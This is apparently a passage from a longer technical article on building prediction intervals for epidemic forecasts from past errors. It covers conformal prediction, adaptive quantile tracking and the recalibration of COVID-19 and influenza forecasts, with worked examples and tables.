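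Even so, many of the models forecast curves that were too flat and turned down too soon. They predicted that hospital admissions would peak in late January, but the peak came in mid-February. Because most weeks in a season are not near the peak, forecasts can be well calibrated over the whole winter and still be wrong about when the pressure on hospitals will ease.

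## COVID-19 death forecasts recalibrated: intervals built from past errors

A forecaster can set an interval's width from the errors the method has already made at the same horizon, instead of deriving it from a model's formula. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) did this in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, using the US hub's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. Recalibration raised coverage of the 80% intervals from 20% to 70% in the winter wave of 2020–21. It also made the intervals 37% wider on average over the two years of the test.

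Williams and Goodman proposed the basic method in 1971. As Gardner describes it, they fitted a model to the first part of a series, forecast from there and recorded the errors. Then they added one observation, refitted the model and repeated the process until they reached the end of the series. The spread of the recorded errors gave the interval for the next forecast. According to Gardner, the procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have used it by 1988. He instead used the model's errors on the data it was fitted to, but these turned out to be too small. Computers have since made the original procedure practical.

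Errors on data the model has not seen come from every source at once, including badly estimated parameters and the wrong choice of model. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, tested how much this helps. They simulated series of 120 observations, fitted models to a moving window of 30, and so collected 81 errors at ten steps ahead. The table shows the coverage of 80% intervals at that horizon when the model was wrong:

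| True process | Fitted model | Interval from formula | Interval from past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Random walk | 92% | 77% |
| Random walk | Stationary | 67% | 73% |
| Stationary | Exponential smoothing | 89% | 79% |
| Stationary | Correct model plus a constant bias | 69% | 75% |

Intervals built from past errors had coverage closer to 80% in all four cases, though always slightly below it. They also reduced the effect of differencing the data the wrong number of times. When the fitted model was right, they did not consistently perform better.

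Lee and Scholtes conclude that forecasts up to ten steps ahead need about 120 observations, and that the forecaster must first make the data stationary. Pakistan's 120 days of data would have met only the first requirement. Applying the method to Pakistan's deaths would also have repeated the fault of using one variance for the whole outbreak.

### Nineteen errors for a 95% interval

Conformal prediction is a newer version of the same idea, with an exact rule for choosing the width. For a ten-day forecast, the simplest form works as follows:

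1. Collect n past errors from ten-day forecasts.
2. Ignore their signs and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 0.95, round up, and take the error with that rank.
4. Add it to the new forecast and subtract it to get the two limits.

With 39 past errors, 0.95 × 40 is 38, so the forecaster takes the 38th smallest error, which is the second largest. If that error is 2,400 cases and the new forecast is 60,000, the interval runs from 57,600 to 62,400.

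The rule uses n + 1 because it counts the next error along with the n past ones. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 40 ranks. It therefore has a 38 in 40 chance (95%) of being no larger than the second largest of the 39 past errors. This result doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or the model to be right.

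With 18 errors, 0.95 × 19 is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, and there is no nineteenth error. The interval then has to be infinite. The smallest number that gives a finite 95% interval is 19, and collecting them from ten-day forecasts that don't overlap takes 190 days. Some forecasters rank the high and low errors separately, so that the interval can be lopsided, and this roughly doubles the requirement:

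| Nominal coverage | Errors needed | Days | Errors needed with separate tails | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 40 | 9 | 90 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 19 | 190 |
| 95% | 19 | 190 | 39 | 390 |
| 99% | 99 | 990 | 199 | 1,990 |

The same limit applies to much longer records if the nominal coverage is high enough. *Extreme conformal prediction* reports a test covering 38 years in which the standard method gave infinite intervals at the two highest coverage levels, up to 99.99%.

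A global forecaster who started on 31 January 2020 could not have published a finite 95% interval of this kind until 8 August. The 19 daily totals available for Hubei on 9 February would have given at most nine ten-day errors, even with overlapping forecasts.

Nineteen past errors are also the fewest that can give a 95% interval. With only 19, the forecast with the largest error alone sets the interval's width. The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of 19 errors a forecaster might have collected. Even if the errors are independent, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that a particular set gives an interval whose true coverage is below 90%.

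Forecasting every day produces 19 errors in only 28 days, but neighbouring forecasts share nine of their ten days. If daily errors are independent, the errors of two ten-day totals that start a day apart have a correlation of 0.9. In the Pakistani deaths model, the correlation would be 0.87. When forecasts are correlated in this way, 190 daily forecasts estimate the average error about as precisely as 19 independent ones. The extra forecasts add some information about the shape of the error distribution, but 28 days still contain only about three separate ten-day periods.

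### Errors on a growing total

Past errors also need rescaling in proportion to the number of new cases expected. An error of 500 cases when the forecaster expected 2,000 new ones corresponds to an error of about 5,000 when the forecaster expects 20,000.

Taking logarithms of the cumulative count can overcorrect, because it turns the errors into percentages of the total. A 10% error on a total of 20,000 is 2,000 cases. The same percentage of a total of a million gives a margin of 100,000, even if the forecaster expects only 20,000 new cases.

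In the 12 rounds of global forecasts, the largest error came in the first, when the forecast was too high by a factor of nearly five. A 90% conformal interval built from 12 errors uses the largest one, so a thirteenth-round forecast of 7 million cases would have had an interval from about 1.4 to 34 million.

Dividing each error by the number of new cases forecast avoids the dependence on old cases:

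$$s = \frac{|C_{T+10}-\hat C_{T+10}|}{\hat C_{T+10}-C_T}$$

Suppose the ranked value of s is 0.4, the current total is 50,000 and the forecast is 58,000. The margin is 40% of the 8,000 predicted new cases, or 3,200, so the interval runs from 54,800 to 61,200. The ratio becomes unstable when the forecaster expects almost no new cases, so a practical version would need to set a minimum for the denominator.

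Scaling past errors does not always improve coverage. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) compares three kinds of interval for the number of people each case infects. On simulated influenza, a standard formula's 95% intervals covered the true value only 51% of the time. Averaged over six nominal levels, the gap between nominal and empirical coverage was 42 percentage points for the formula and 4 for intervals built from unscaled past errors. Dividing the errors by the model's own standard errors first raised the gap to 11 points, evidently because those standard errors were a poor measure of scale.

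### Widening after a miss

The ranking rule assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which an epidemic can contradict within a week. Adaptive methods respond to the misses themselves. In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues call quantile tracking, the half-width q changes after each outcome:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta(\text{err}_t - \alpha)$$

Here err is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, α is the intended share of misses, and η sets the step size. For example, suppose a 95% interval has a half-width of 5,000 cases and η = 1,000. After a miss, the half-width rises by 1,000 × (1 − 0.05) = 950, to 5,950. If the next forecast is a hit, it falls by 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, to 5,900. One miss widens the interval as much as 19 hits narrow it, so the width settles only when about one forecast in 20 misses.

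An older method, adaptive conformal inference, changes the nominal level instead of the width. After a miss, it might raise the level from 95% to 95.5%. With only 19 past errors, any level above 95% gives an infinitely wide interval, so the first miss in a short epidemic record would make the next interval useless.

With ten-day forecasts, the forecaster learns today whether the forecast from ten days ago was a hit. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, adapt the rule to this delay. If q is now the half-width of the forecast published on day t:

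$$q_t = q_{t-1} + \eta(\text{err}_{t-10} - \alpha)$$

Suppose an epidemic changes so that every forecast published from day 0 onwards is off by 10,000 cases, after a long run of hits. The rule then gives:

| Day of forecast | Latest known result | Half-width | Outcome of this forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hit | 5,000 | Miss |
| 9 | Hit | 4,550 | Miss |
| 10 | Miss | 5,500 | Miss |
| 14 | Miss | 9,300 | Miss |
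| 15 | Miss | 10,250 | Hit |
| 24 | Miss | 18,800 | Hit |
| 25 | Hit | 18,750 | Hit |

The intervals keep narrowing for nine days after the forecasts start to miss. Fifteen forecasts in a row miss, compared with six if each result were available before the next forecast. The half-width then grows larger than needed, because the results of earlier misses keep arriving after the interval is wide enough. Shrinking by 50 cases a day, it takes 176 days to return to 10,000.

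A larger η would shorten the run of misses but increase the overshoot. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the largest recent error, which is 1,000 in this example once the 10,000-case errors are known. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off. After a sudden change, settings that adapt slowly can leave coverage too low for a long time, while settings that adapt quickly make both coverage and width oscillate. The paper's method combines many settings and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. In one simulation of one-step forecasts, this made 90% intervals about 2% narrower than a single standard setting did, with coverage still close to 90%.

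### Deaths in California

Angelopoulos and colleagues took the hub ensemble's four-week-ahead death forecasts from late 2020 to late 2022 and adjusted the upper and lower limits separately, using two additions to the basic rule. The first responds to the accumulated surplus or shortage of misses, so a long run of misses produces a stronger correction. The second is a model that predicts the ensemble's next error from its three latest errors and the three latest case and death counts in all 50 states.

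| | Original ensemble | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in ten weeks of the winter wave | 20% | 70% |
| Coverage over the whole period | 82% | 86% |
| Longest run of misses | 6 | 2 |
| Average width (deaths) | 625 | 858 |
| Median width (deaths) | 512 | 688 |

The original intervals missed eight of the ten outcomes during the wave, mostly because the ensemble kept forecasting too few deaths, while the recalibrated intervals missed three. Ten forecasts from one wave are limited evidence of improvement, especially since four-week forecasts made a week apart overlap. Over the whole period, the original intervals already covered slightly more than 80% of outcomes, so by widening them, recalibration moved their coverage further from the nominal level.

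Some of the gain may come from the extra width. Multiplying every original interval by 1.37 would have given the same average width, and Angelopoulos and colleagues do not make that comparison. They attribute the gain to the second model, which could use the ensemble's mistakes in other states to correct its forecasts for California. But most states entered the wave at about the same time, and errors in other states also take four weeks to become known, so the recent case counts, which do not have that delay, may have been more useful.

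### Influenza forecasts reshaped

Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, correct the whole forecast distribution instead of one interval. They calculate the probability that each past forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. These probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecaster is calibrated, but too many fall close to 0 or 1 if the forecaster is overconfident.

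The correction replaces each nominal quantile with the forecast quantile that had the intended share of past outcomes below it. If 2.5% of past outcomes fell below a forecaster's 0.5% quantile, the 0.5% quantile of the next forecast becomes the lower limit of the 95% interval. The upper limit works the same way, so the correction can widen, narrow or shift an interval.

They tested this on 27 influenza forecasters, using nine seasons of retrospective forecasts for the United States and its ten health regions. The targets included the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead. For each season, they estimated the correction from the other eight. They used only forecasts made within three weeks of the same calendar week, because forecasters tend to make opposite errors before and after the peak, and a single correction for the whole season would mix them.

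Rumack and colleagues measure calibration by entropy, which is zero when the probabilities are even and negative otherwise, so their results do not translate directly into coverage or width. After recalibration, entropy was close to zero for 25 of the 27 forecasters. The other two had been worse than a forecast that treated every outcome as equally likely. Recalibration improved overall accuracy about as much as shortening the horizon by a week would. For an ensemble of all 27, the improvement was equivalent to shortening it by about two days, and combining the forecasts before recalibrating worked better than recalibrating them first.

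The test conditions favoured recalibration because influenza returns every winter, the forecasters used one forecasting method throughout, and early seasons were corrected with data from later ones, which would be impossible in practice. Accuracy improved with about 150 past values for a simple two-parameter correction and about 300 for a more flexible one. A single series would take more than four years to supply 150 non-overlapping ten-day forecasts. Rumack and colleagues obtained these numbers of values from two and four seasons, respectively, by pooling 11 locations, but the locations share the same winters, so the pooled values provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

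A forecaster could recalibrate COVID-19 forecasts using all past forecasts, only the most recent ones, or only those made when cases were moving in the same direction as they are now. With little data, the forecaster may not notice that the pattern of errors has changed and may make a correction that worsens the forecasts.

### ARIMA, smoothing and dengue

Wang and Hyndman's own method adds to the delayed rule a forecast of the next error, which is the average of two predictions. The first uses past errors at the same horizon, which for good ten-day forecasts should be correlated only up to nine days apart. The second uses the errors expected at shorter horizons, since a forecast that is too low on day nine will probably be too low on day ten.

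Wang and Hyndman tested the new method on monthly spending in Australian cafes and restaurants, averaging forecasts from ARIMA and two exponential smoothing models. They used 20 years of data to fit the models and five more to collect errors. Simpler conformal methods covered too few outcomes at eight months ahead and beyond. At ten months, the new method's 90% intervals covered 89.6% of outcomes overall and 85% in the worst stretch of the test. The corresponding figures for adaptive conformal inference were 88.2% and 75%, even though they had tuned it on the test data. The new method's intervals were 18% wider.

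For daily electricity demand, the formula-based intervals from a regression with ARIMA errors were too wide, so using past errors could narrow them. But after September 2014, intervals from the simpler conformal methods often covered too few outcomes. The new method largely avoided this by producing wider intervals.

The extra steps may be unnecessary for a long, fairly stable series. *pyconformal* (2026) applied the plain ranking rule to three real series, using only the errors known at each forecast origin. With about 1,390 outcomes per horizon, its 90% intervals reached 90% coverage. Wang and Hyndman's method without its error forecasts did too, but its intervals were 1.6 to 3 times as wide. No new epidemic has a record that long at a ten-day horizon.

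Tests on epidemic counts are less informative so far. *TREA-Net* (2026) adds 90% conformal intervals to eight-week-ahead dengue forecasts for Malaysia and Mexico. The intervals contain nearly all later observations in the four areas it illustrates, but these are too few examples to tell whether the intervals are well calibrated or slightly too wide.

### An average over the long run

The adaptive methods guarantee that, as the number of forecasts grows, the share of intervals containing the actual count will approach the nominal level, or at least not stay below it. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the epidemic behaves. Quantile tracking requires only that the errors stay within some limit, which the forecaster doesn't have to know.

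The proof follows from the update formula. Every miss beyond the intended share adds to the width, so a large surplus of misses would make the interval wider than any error that occurs, and the misses would stop. For a delay of h days, a largest error b and a starting half-width q₀, Wang and Hyndman show that after n forecasts the share of misses differs from α by at most

$$\frac{b + |q_0| + \eta h}{\eta n}$$

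In the ten-day example, with b = 10,000, this is 25/n, so coverage is guaranteed to be at least 90% only after 500 daily forecasts. This is a worst case, and actual coverage will usually reach 90% sooner.

A guarantee of long-run coverage helps least at the start of a new wave. Two years of daily forecasts with exactly 95% coverage still contain about 36 misses, and all of them could fall in the first five weeks of one wave. When the wave begins, the intervals still have the widths that suited the quiet period before it. Wang and Hyndman say that long-run calibration does not protect against low coverage over shorter periods.

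*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* finds that 90% intervals for official 14-day forecasts often had close to 90% coverage. For influenza, coverage was usually higher, but it dropped in mid-November, when hospital admissions rose earlier than expected. The evaluation did not test conformal methods.

Angelopoulos and colleagues reply that nobody can do better without assumptions. If the next outcome could be anything, only an infinite interval is sure to have the right coverage on that particular day. They are right, and an ARIMA formula has no guarantee either when its model is wrong. But to protect against misses at the start of a wave, the forecaster then has to use information about the epidemic, such as rising cases or outbreaks in neighbouring places, and the long-run guarantee does not show whether they have used it well.

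A forecaster could build intervals only from errors made while cases were rising, along the lines that Rumack and colleagues suggest. The forecaster would have to recognise the rise in time and would need errors from enough earlier rises. A wave that grows for 60 days gives six non-overlapping ten-day errors, so a 95% interval for growing epidemics would need data from four waves.
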